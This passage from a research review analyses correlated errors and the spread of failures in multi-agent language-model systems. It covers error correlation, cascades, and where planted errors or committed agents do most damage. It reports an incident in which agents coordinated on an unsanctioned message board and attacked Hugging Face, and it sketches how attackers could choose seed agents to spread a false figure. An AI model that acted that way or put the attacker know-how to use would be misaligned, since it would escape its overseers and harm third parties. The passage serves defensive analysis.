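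Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for the correlated weaknesses of agents built on similar models. They list it separately from errors that cascade through a network and from conformity, where agents reinforce each other's mistakes. The term covers both a shared susceptibility to a persuasive message, which one agent can pass to another, and a shared tendency to misread the same table. Engineers need to distinguish the two, because removing the links between agents stops the message from spreading but doesn't stop each copy from misreading the table.

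### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models, from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. The models answered separately, so messages between them cannot explain the agreement.

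In the second set, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and about 7 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different developers. A team built from the best models of several developers is therefore less diverse than one would expect from the number of developers.

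Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are much more common than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 70 percent of mistaken models choose the first while 15 percent choose each of the others. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then give the same answer about 54 percent of the time.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for the general appeal of some wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. They then scored the pair's excess agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the two models' writing was by how much smaller their texts became when compressed together rather than separately. The average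 excess was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. Models therefore share errors beyond what the general appeal of wrong answers explains, but much less than a comparison with random choice implies.

Shared errors also weaken review. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model judge other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. If the warehouse reviewer runs on the same base model as the workers, it may share their error and approve 40,000 parcels a day without any other agent persuading it.

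### The effective number of agents

Adding agents to a team helps less when their errors are correlated. To see how much less, score each of N agents 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of each score and r the correlation between any two. The sum of the scores has variance Nv + N(N − 1)rv, because each of the N agents forms a pair with N − 1 others. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that are wrong:

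v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

For M independent agents, this variance would be v/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent agents:

N/[1 + (N − 1)r].

Begin, Gho and colleagues (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 2026) measured r for four small open models. The models answered questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong option, in separate runs. The average correlation was 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4, independent agents, and ten agents with the lower correlation are equivalent to about 2.2. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent agents at the higher correlation and 2.5 at the lower.

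They also let copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trade in a prediction market, where each agent could buy shares in the answer it believed. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, compared with 70 percent for a single agent.

Most of the correlation between the agents' errors was present without any prices. For copies of this model, the correlation was 0.59 in the separate runs and 0.64 to 0.68 in the markets where all agents were honest. Because each agent in the markets saw the current price before it traded, an observer might mistakenly blame the correlated errors on imitation.

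Copies can have highly correlated errors even if chance affects each copy separately. Suppose 30 percent of the warehouse tables are ambiguous. Each copy misreads an ambiguous table with probability 0.9 and a clear one with probability 0.05, independently of the other copies. Each copy then misreads 30.5 percent of the tables overall. Because the copies' errors are related only through the table, r is the variance of the misreading probability across tables (0.152) divided by the variance of a single copy's score (0.212), which is 0.72.

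The correlation therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so an effective number measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may have raised the correlation. It also depends on how decisively the model answers. Increasing the randomness of Llama's output lowered r from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Preference optimization, a training stage that steers a model toward answers that raters prefer, raised r from 0.56 to 0.80 in one open 8-billion-parameter model.

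*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast 568 events. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error includes the same outcome, and this alone produces a correlation. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would have a correlation of exactly 1, so the 0.77 doesn't show that the three models share specific mistakes.

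### Copies that are wrong together

A team with several checkers fails when all of them miss the same error. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often this happens, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Each simulated player followed one of two conventions for giving and reading hints. Language models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and had to infer each player's convention. The table covers only players that had received a hint, so the models had some evidence about them.

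| Model | One copy wrong, percent | All three copies wrong, percent | Expected if independent, percent | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32 | 16 | 3.4 | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 13 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.7 | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 9 | 0.15 | 1.11 |

The last column gives the number of independent copies that would all be wrong as often as the three actual copies are. If one copy is wrong with probability p and all three are wrong with probability P, this number is ln P/ln p. It isn't directly comparable to N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which is based on how much the share of wrong agents varies.

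Individual errors fell by almost two thirds from the least accurate model to the most accurate, but joint failures fell by less than half. The better models mostly eliminated errors on which their copies disagreed and kept the errors their copies shared. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all did the same 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for about 13 times as long didn't help, and three copies were still worth about 1.1 independent ones.

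Most of this joint failure comes from players that are hard for every model to read. A calculation based only on each player's difficulty and each model's accuracy predicts 4 to 11 times as many joint failures as would occur if the models failed independently. Opus 5.5 had 66 percent more joint failures than this calculation predicts, while GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 did not exceed the prediction. Mixing base models can therefore remove only part of the problem. In teams of three different Claude models, all three were wrong about 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for three copies of Opus 5.5, although the models in the mixed teams were individually less accurate.

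The prompt can be a common cause too. When a player had received no hint, most sampled answers were convention A, which the prompt listed first. After Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of A and B, the models still mostly answered A. An observer who saw dozens of agents settle on A could easily mistake this for a consensus.

Shared errors can raise or lower a team's failure rate, depending on how the team uses its agents. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If the proposal fails when either is wrong, it fails 36 percent of the time with independent errors but only 20 percent with fully shared ones. If it fails only when both are wrong, as with two reviewers checking the same figure, fully shared errors raise the failure rate from 4 to 20 percent.

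### One message that persuades every copy

Shared susceptibility matters once a message starts to circulate. As an invented example, suppose each adopter has four contacts that no other adopter reaches, and each message converts a contact with probability 0.2. Each adopter then converts an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others, so cascades die out, reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 adopters, including the seed.

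Now suppose a quarter of messages convert each contact with probability 0.8, and the rest never convert anyone. The average transmission probability is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. But when the message is one of the persuasive ones, each adopter converts 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 others on average, and the cascade almost always grows until it runs out of agents.

| Step | Average new adopters per message, all messages alike | Average new adopters per message, a quarter persuasive |
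|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 84 |

The first step is the same in both columns, so an engineer who tests many messages on single links will measure an average p of 0.2 either way. The columns differ at later steps because a message that spreads easily at the first step also spreads easily at the second. The number of new adopters at step g is (4p)^g. Averaging p first gives 0.8^g, but the correct average over messages is 0.25 × 3.2^g. At step 5 the correct average is 84, but no actual cascade matches it, because three quarters of messages produce no adopters and the rest produce about 336 each.

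The large cascades in this example occur because all agents are susceptible to the same messages. If the agents instead ran on unrelated models, and each message could persuade a different random quarter of them, again with probability 0.8, the average transmission probability would still be 0.2. But on average only one of an adopter's four contacts would be susceptible, so the adopter would convert an average of 0.8 others and every cascade would die out. Real mixed teams will fall between these extremes, because different models share some of their weaknesses.

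The calculation also assumes that a message stays persuasive as agents pass it on. If every rewrite had a fresh one-in-four chance of being persuasive, each adopter would again convert only 0.8 others on average.

Repeated exposure also adds less when messages differ in persuasiveness. If every message has a transmission probability of 0.2, two adopting contacts convert an agent with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If instead a quarter of messages have a transmission probability of 0.8 and the rest have none, the average for one contact is still 0.2, but for two it is only 0.25 × (1 − 0.2²), or 0.24. An agent that has resisted once has probably received a message that persuades no copy of the model, so hearing it again seldom changes the outcome. An independent cascade would therefore overestimate the spread in dense networks, as it did for Niu and colleagues.

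An engineer should look at the distribution of cascade sizes for individual messages and keep plain claims separate from those framed as orders or policy. In several frameworks, Xie and colleagues found success rates near zero for plain claims and near 100 percent for framed ones, which is close to the mixture in the example.

### How a common cause imitates a cascade

Common causes can produce data that look very much like spreading. In the earlier example, where 30 percent of the tables are ambiguous, suppose the budget worker receives the staffing worker's draft but ignores it. If the staffing worker has misread the table, the table is probably ambiguous, so the budget worker also misreads it 80 percent of the time. If the staffing worker has read it correctly, the budget worker misreads it only 9 percent of the time.

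An observer who thinks the draft caused this difference would estimate a transmission probability of (0.80 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or 0.78, although the true value is zero.

With a third copy, the failures look even more like spreading. The third copy misreads the table 5 percent of the time when neither of the other two has misread it, 43 percent when one has, and 89 percent when both have. These figures resemble a response function that rises with the number of adopting contacts, but the copies have not influenced each other.

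The order of events doesn't show whether an error spread between two copies of a model or arose in each independently. Agents finish at different times, so even with independent errors, a log may show one worker's error, then a message to the other worker, then the same error by that second worker. Similar wording doesn't show that the error spread either, because two copies may phrase the same misreading in the same way. A random codeword like the one Xie and colleagues tracked would be better evidence, but ordinary errors don't contain one.

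Spiro came across this problem when he tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters. He examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts tended to move toward those of three language models, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the human and the model forecasts had moved closer to what actually happened, and once Spiro accounted for this, he found no clear sign that the models had any influence. A small influence remains possible, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

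### Tests that separate the two

Experiments can distinguish common causes from spreading, because the experimenter decides which agents receive the error and which messages get through.

| Test | Result if the failures have a common cause | Result if the failures spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links but keep all other inputs | Agents still fail together | Joint failures become rarer |
| Plant an error in one agent only | The other agents don't change | More of the other agents fail |
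| Replace some copies with another base model | The replacements make the shared error less often | The result depends on whether the new model believes the message |

Cutting the links between agents is the simplest of these tests. The agents work on the same inputs but no longer see each other's output, so any remaining joint failures must have a cause other than those messages. But messages also carry corrections and useful information, so cutting them may create new errors and hide the benefit of stopping a false claim. A fairer comparison replaces only the false claim with the correct one and leaves the rest of the message intact.

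The most direct evidence of influence comes from planting an error in one agent and comparing the other agents in runs with and without it. Yu and colleagues did this with REPA and found that an error planted in one agent did far less harm than one that all agents received. Each comparison must be repeated because an agent's output can change by chance. Such a test shows how far an error can spread, but not whether a particular past failure arose by spreading.

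The effect of mixing base models is harder to interpret, because mixing changes both the errors agents make on their own and how easily other agents persuade them. Laustsen and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they give up their own answer. So if joint failures become rarer after a change of model, the new agents may be better at reading the table or just harder to persuade.

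Combining the tests solves this problem. Replacing copies with other models while the links are cut shows how much of the joint failure came from the shared base model. Making the same replacement with the links open and an error planted in one agent shows how much the shared model helped the error spread.

Changing the instructions, like replacing the model, can make errors less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, r fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.40 they got by mixing Llama and Qwen models. A team whose copies share a prompt therefore also needs to be compared with a team that uses the same base model but different instructions.

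When experiments are impossible, researchers can sometimes make a rougher comparison using existing groups. Beaumaster and Schrater studied human forecasters, some of whom had received the same randomly assigned training and some of whom belonged to teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy, they found that shared training did not increase joint errors, but that pairs on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. This suggests that the joint errors came from shared information, although people may not have joined teams at random. The same comparison would be informative for agents, for which a shared base model is likely to matter much more than a short training course does for people.

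### The 17.2-fold amplification of errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of "independent" agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. They attribute the larger figure to mistakes that cascade unchecked to the final output, which sounds like evidence of spreading.

But the independent agents exchanged no messages. Each sent its result to an aggregator, a final step that joined the results without comparing them, so an error could reach the final output, but no agent could pick it up from another. Teams in which all agents read each other's messages had a lower amplification factor, 7.8.

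Kim, Gu and colleagues define the figure of 17.2 as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, not as a ratio of wrong answers. They estimated it from records of the agents' output. But they found no coordination failures in the independent teams, because those agents had nothing to coordinate, so it is hard to say what the figure measures.

The difference in task failures is much smaller. Averaged over six sets of tasks, single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time, teams with a central coordinator 53.7 percent, and independent teams 63.0 percent, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. The independent teams may have done worse partly because the researchers divided a fixed computing budget among the agents, so each could do less work. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor did not significantly predict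 success.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the ratio between the two figures, about 3.9, without any spreading between workers. It assumes that n workers err independently with probability p, that a single surviving error ruins the result, and that a central agent catches each error with probability d. A team without such a checker fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This has the same form as the independent cascade formula for m adopting contacts, although the workers do not influence each other. A checker that catches a fraction d of errors reduces p to p(1 − d). When errors are rare, the failure rate without the checker is about 1/(1 − d) times the rate with it, so a ratio of 3.9 means the checker catches about 74 percent of errors.

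However, the model can't explain the 17.2 itself, because the failure probability with n workers is at most n times that of one worker, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for copies of one base model. If their errors coincide, the chance that at least one is wrong is smaller than the formula predicts.

### The Hugging Face incident

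Agents clearly did communicate in the incident described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unsanctioned message board. According to a secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, there were more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack.

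Agents in separate environments probably couldn't have coordinated for days without these messages. But we can't tell from the numbers why any particular agent joined. The messages may have persuaded it, or its training and task may already have inclined it to cheat, in which case the board only provided the means. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, which is compatible with both explanations. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with the board closed, and again with the board open but the posts that proposed the attack removed.

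## Whether network position predicts where failures spread

A cascade model may still rank starting points correctly even when it gets the size of the spread wrong. In the small teams that Xie and colleagues tested, counting each agent's contacts was enough to identify the manager as the most dangerous starting point. Larger populations are a harder test because they have thousands of possible starting points.

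### Overturning a convention

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how many stubborn agents it takes to make a population change its habits. They used the word-matching game of Flint and colleagues, in which two agents score if they choose the same word from a pair. Each simulated agent drew its word using choice probabilities already measured for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, given its recent encounters, so no language model ran during the simulations.

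In these tests, committed agents always said one word of a pair. The other agents started with memories full of successful encounters using the other word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of the runs. Passaro and colleagues measured it for 11 word pairs, four models and both directions of change, which gives 88 cases for each network and placement.

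The committed agents were placed among the best-connected agents, among the least-connected, or at random, in two networks of 10,000 agents each. In the first network, agents have 8.6 contacts on average, but a few hubs have up to 100. In the second, 84 percent of agents have four or five contacts.

The table's last column is not in the paper, but one can calculate it from the networks' degree distributions. Each link has one end at each of the two agents it connects, so an agent with 50 contacts has 50 link ends.

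| Network | Placement | Median critical fraction, percent | Link ends held by the committed agents, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | Hubs | 2.6 | 16 |
| Very unequal | Random | 16.0 | 16 |
| Very unequal | Low-degree agents | 34.9 | 17 |
| Nearly equal | Hubs | 6.4 | 13 |
| Nearly equal | Random | 12.8 | 13 |
| Nearly equal | Low-degree agents | 15.4 | 13 |

On the unequal network, an attacker needs only about a sixth as many agents at the hubs as at random positions. The last column suggests that this is because hubs take part in more encounters. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents average 54.8 contacts, so they hold 0.025 × 54.8/8.64, or about 16 percent, of all link ends. Each encounter in the main simulations starts with a randomly chosen link, so these hubs take part in as many encounters as 16 percent of agents chosen at random. The population seems to tip when its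 members meet committed agents often enough, wherever those agents are in the network.

This calculation compares medians, so its result may not hold in all 88 cases. The result also depends on how the simulation picks encounters. If it first picked an agent and then one of that agent's contacts, hubs would have fewer encounters and would probably lose part of their advantage. The networks were also random, so an agent's position was little more than its number of contacts. In a real organization, an agent with few contacts might be the only link between two departments.

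### Exceptions to the hub rule

Switching the population never took a larger committed share at the hubs than at random positions, or at random positions than among low-degree agents, but the size of the difference varied enormously. For QwQ-32B and the words "young" and "old", switching the population in one direction took a committed share of 97.7 percent at the hubs and 99.2 percent at random positions. In the other direction, less than 0.1 percent at the hubs was enough. In cases like this one, the model's preference for one word matters far more than where the committed agents are. Such cases also explain why the mean critical fraction for hubs, 9 percent, is more than three times the median.

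With Llama, six of the nine word pairs tested in the easier direction needed only 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 to overturn the starting convention, so the agents' placement hardly mattered. In another 15 cases, all with Llama, the starting convention collapsed without any committed agents, so there was nothing to overturn.

The structure of the whole network had a less consistent effect than placement did. When each agent had four contacts, Phi-4 populations gave up their preferred word once 13 percent of agents, placed at random, were committed. When every agent could meet every other, it took 29 percent. Llama populations showed the reverse order, needing 31 percent on the sparse network and 24 percent on the full one. In five of the eight combinations of model and direction, the sparse network was the easiest to tip and the full one the hardest.

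Without committed agents, the network also rarely changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" won at least 99.5 percent of runs when any two agents could meet, while "short" won at least 94.5 percent when each agent had four contacts.

The 42 combinations exclude two Llama word pairs that didn't reliably settle, one of which was "young" and "old". With that pair, populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on a word when everyone could meet everyone, but they always did when connected by either of the two networks with nearly equal degrees. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the links before every encounter, so it depended on agents meeting the same contacts repeatedly. A mean-field model that treats contacts as independent leaves out these repeated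 meetings.

### Populations that drift by themselves

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The paper concerns classical consensus theory, in which each agent holds a number and repeatedly moves it toward its contacts' numbers. Here the number is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns to a claim.

Dhayalkar tests three assumptions of the theory:

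- An agent's new position is a weighted average of its own position and the positions it can see, so it never lies outside their range.
- Exchanges leave the average position of the population unchanged.
- The weights depend on who is connected to whom, and not on what a message says.

If an agent at x hears a peer at y and moves to x′, the weight it gives the peer is

(x′ − x)/(y − x).

An agent at 0.50 that hears 0.80 from a peer and moves to 0.65 has given the peer a weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.44 instead, the weight is −0.2, which no average can produce.

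Dhayalkar measured such moves for eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 45 claims and four wordings of the peer's message. All three assumptions failed. Depending on the model, agents left the range of visible positions in 22 to 68 percent of exchanges. When the two agents disagreed by at least 0.30, the weight was negative in 5 to 24 percent of exchanges.

Agents' stated beliefs also drift when no peer says anything, and some of this drift happens to be away from the peer's belief. When Dhayalkar counted moves out of the range only if they went against this drift, the share fell to between 4 and 38 percent. The figures for negative weights are not corrected for drift, so they overstate how often agents reject a peer's view because of the message.

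A small drift in belief can determine the final outcome. If every exchange raises the average belief by 0.02, a population that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after 30 rounds. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses, populations of the two smallest Qwen models came to believe false claims on every network tested, and populations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B did so in 83 and 88 percent of runs. The other four models rejected the claims, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

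Groups of 12 actual agents gave similar results. Changing the network shifted the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 for any one model, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. These groups discussed only two false claims, so the results are weak evidence of how often populations of agents running a given model would come to believe false claims in general.

Who talks to whom makes little difference if every agent drifts in the same direction regardless of its contacts. In the large simulations, neither the average number of contacts nor algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a network is, explained any of the variation in the final average belief.

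That result is weaker evidence against the classical theory than Dhayalkar suggests. In the version where exchanges preserve the average, every connected network ends at the average it started with, and connectivity determines only how quickly agents get there. The theory therefore also predicts that connectivity explains none of the final average. It fails because it predicts that the average stays constant, and the agents' average changes.

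### Committed agents that persuade nobody

Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10 percent of the agents at a belief of 0.95. This moved the final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100 percent to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91 to 17 percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

The definition of consensus accounts for part of this. A run counted as a consensus if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 0.12. Suppose 10 percent of agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree exactly on 0.14, which is where Llama's 12-agent groups ended on false claims. If the calculation includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is

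√(0.1 × 0.9) × (0.95 − 0.14) ≈ 0.24,

or twice the limit. The run would count as a failure to agree even though 90 percent of the population agrees perfectly. The committed agents certainly failed to win over the rest, but the consensus rate doesn't show that they divided the rest.

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect what committed agents achieve.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
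|---|---|---|
| Task | Say the same word as a partner | Judge how probable a claim is |
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters |
| Other agents at the start | All use the opposing word | Average belief of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Committed agents | As many as needed, in three placements | At most 10 percent, with no comparison of placements |
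| Outcome | Share needed to switch the population | Final average belief and agreement |

These results are compatible because the two tasks differ in whether they reward agreement. In the word game, an agent gains by matching its partner, so every agent that switches gives others a reason to switch too. Agents judging a factual claim get no such reward, and they tend toward the answer their underlying model favors. Even in the word game, 10 percent of agents placed at random would usually have been too few to displace a preferred word, since the median critical fractions for doing so ranged from 12 to 44 percent across models and networks.

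Both studies found that the network as a whole seldom determines which side wins, and that the base model matters a great deal. Only Passaro and colleagues tested whether some positions are more dangerous than others, and they found that some are. Dhayalkar's title is therefore broader than the evidence. In Dhayalkar's simulation, each agent listened to one random contact per round, so hubs were still heard more often than other agents, and placing the committed agents at the hubs might have changed the result.

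### A model borrowed from magnets

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict opinions directly from the network. They adapted the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets and in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors.

Their groups had 32 agents, each with a persona or a worked solution to a different math problem. The agents answered a two-choice question, exchanged short messages and answered again, for eight rounds. Each link was friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt told an agent which contacts it tended to agree with. The questions were political statements and competition math problems. The researchers kept the questions that drew the most varied answers, so the results apply to questions on which the agents were undecided.

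Call the two answers +1 and −1. Let F be the number of friendly contacts that answered +1 minus the number that answered −1, and let U be the same difference for unfriendly contacts. The model gives the probability that an agent answers +1 in the next round as

1/(1 + exp(−(aF + bU + g))),

where a and b are the strengths of the two kinds of link and g is the agent's own leaning. El and colleagues write the formula with three strengths, but these reduce to two.

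For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a was 3.00 and b was −0.47. An agent with no leaning of its own therefore gives the same answer as its only contact 95 percent of the time if that contact is friendly and 38 percent if it is unfriendly.

If all links are friendly and m of an agent's k contacts have adopted an answer, F is m − (k − m) = 2m − k. The model is then a gradual version of Watts's threshold rule, with a threshold near one half that shifts with the agent's leaning. In the independent cascade, contacts that have not adopted the answer have no influence, but here they make the agent less likely to adopt it.

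### Predicting new questions and networks

El and colleagues had to fit the link strengths separately for each base model and type of question before making predictions. They also fitted a formula that calculates an agent's leaning from numerical representations of its persona and the question. They based both fits on how opinions changed from one round to the next on half of the questions. The fitted model then predicted opinions on the other half from the agents' first answers, the network and the personas.

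The table shows how well the model predicted all later rounds on random networks that were not used to fit it. The score is the average accuracy across four cases, defined by which answer the agent gave and whether it had just changed its answer. The alternative "group average" includes each agent's leaning but replaces its contacts' opinions with the average opinion of the whole group.

| Questions | Base model | First answers never change, percent | Group average, percent | Ising-type model, percent |
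|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Political | Gemma-3n-E4B | 59.3 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Political | Qwen3.5-9B | 65.1 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Political | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
| Math | GPT-4o-mini | 55.0 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Math | Gemma-3n-E4B | 62.2 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Math | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The Ising-type model has the best score in every row. A third alternative, which uses only each agent's own leaning, scored between 45 and 60 percent. The questions and the networks are both new, so these are predictions, unlike the curve fits of Xie and colleagues.

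How much the network helps depends on the base model. The network adds 20 percentage points to the group average for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, but at most one point for Llama on math and for Gemma on either math or political statements. Some of the gain comes from knowing which contacts are friendly, which is unrelated to how central an agent is.

For GPT-4o-mini, El and colleagues also tested three kinds of network not used in the fitting, including square and triangular grids. Scores for all later rounds ranged from 60 to 89 percent, higher than every simple alternative. In a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores were about 70 percent for political statements and 67 percent for math.

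The model predicts how common each outcome is better than it predicts what a particular group will do. Its predicted shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their majority were within about 3 to 5 percentage points of the observed shares on average. But identical groups often ended differently when the researchers ran them again, which limits how accurate any prediction for a single group can be.

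El and colleagues did not plant an opinion in different agents to see which had the most influence, though they list such interventions as future work. The model also does not account for the content of the messages. An engineer could use it to choose agents to test, but nobody has checked whether those agents are the dangerous ones.

### Agents that stand in for people

Some studies use language-model agents to learn about human society, so their results must also hold for people. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) gave copies of GPT-4o-mini names, jobs and personalities, and let them post on simulated social networks with 100 or 168 members. They tested four rumors, including one that someone had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. A rumor reached between 0 and 83 percent of the agents, depending on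 the network, the personas and how the rumor started.

On a network with a few hubs, all four rumors spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. When the starting points and the posting were random, all four had limited reach. When the hubs posted most but the rumors started elsewhere, the dinosaur rumor still spread widely but others did not. A hub's influence depended on how often it posted as well as how many contacts it had, much as in the word game.

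The comparison between different networks is less reliable. Every simulation had 500 posts, an average of five per agent on the 100-agent networks but only about three on the 168-agent network taken from Facebook. This may partly explain why rumors spread least on the Facebook network. The prompt also showed every agent the full list of rumors and asked it to mark each one true or false, so an agent could come to believe a rumor that none of its contacts had mentioned.

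Hu and colleagues present their agents as substitutes for people. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested how well such substitutes work, using two surveys from the United States and one from South Korea, with 1,571 respondents in total. Respondents reported whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. The researchers gave language models each respondent's profile, including information about the people the respondent talked to, and asked the models to answer as that person.

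The models' answers were too predictable compared with people's. Among people, the correlation between believing and sharing a claim was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. In the simulated answers it was 0.93, 0.96 and 0.75. The profiles explained 4 to 23 percent of the variation in people's answers, but 58 to 86 percent in the simulated ones. Removing the information about a person's network made predictions of the human answers clearly worse, but hardly affected predictions of the simulated answers.

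Part of this gap may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation that single human answers still contain. Averaging doesn't as easily explain why attitudes such as trust in science crowded out the network information.

In the survey, the models read a description of someone's social circle but no messages from its members, so the result doesn't mean that language-model agents ignore each other. Laustsen and colleagues found that agents often change their answers when they do receive messages. Simulated agents could therefore respond too strongly to the posts they read and too weakly to the kind of social circle they are told they have.

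None of this matters for a team of agents that writes warehouse proposals, because the agents themselves are the subject of the study. If copies of mistral:7b reshare a post after two of their contacts have, Baumann and Starnini have learned something about mistral:7b, even if people would behave differently. A claim about people needs human data as well. El and colleagues likewise call any resemblance between their own groups and human opinion dynamics a hypothesis.

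### Choosing several starting points

An attacker may be able to plant an error in several agents at once, so an engineer would like to know which small set of agents is the most dangerous. The standard way to find such a set is a greedy algorithm, described for example in *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019). It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the agent that most increases the expected spread.

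This works well if returns diminish, meaning that an agent adds no more to a large set of seeds than it would have added to a smaller set within it. Mathematicians call such a function submodular. Suppose the best possible set has b seeds. At any point in the search, adding all b of them would close the gap to the best result. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/b of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. After b steps, the remaining gap is at most

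(1 − 1/b)^b

of the best result. That is 25 percent for two seeds and never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible spread.

Kempe and colleagues proved that adding initial failures has diminishing returns for the average spread in the independent cascade and linear threshold models. They also conjectured a more general rule, which *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* later proved. If each agent's response to its contacts has diminishing returns, so does the average spread. An engineer who trusts the general threshold model can therefore check for diminishing returns one agent at a time.

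### An agent that needs two adopting contacts

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, read documents from outside the company, and an attacker can plant a false figure with any two of them. A reviewer reads the reports from A and B and accepts a figure only if both include it. The reviewer sends its own report to 20 agents that accept everything in it. C and D each have two readers of their own, which also accept everything they read.

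| Seeds | Agents that end up with the false figure |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 3 |
| A and C | 4 |
| C and D | 6 |
| A and B | 23 |

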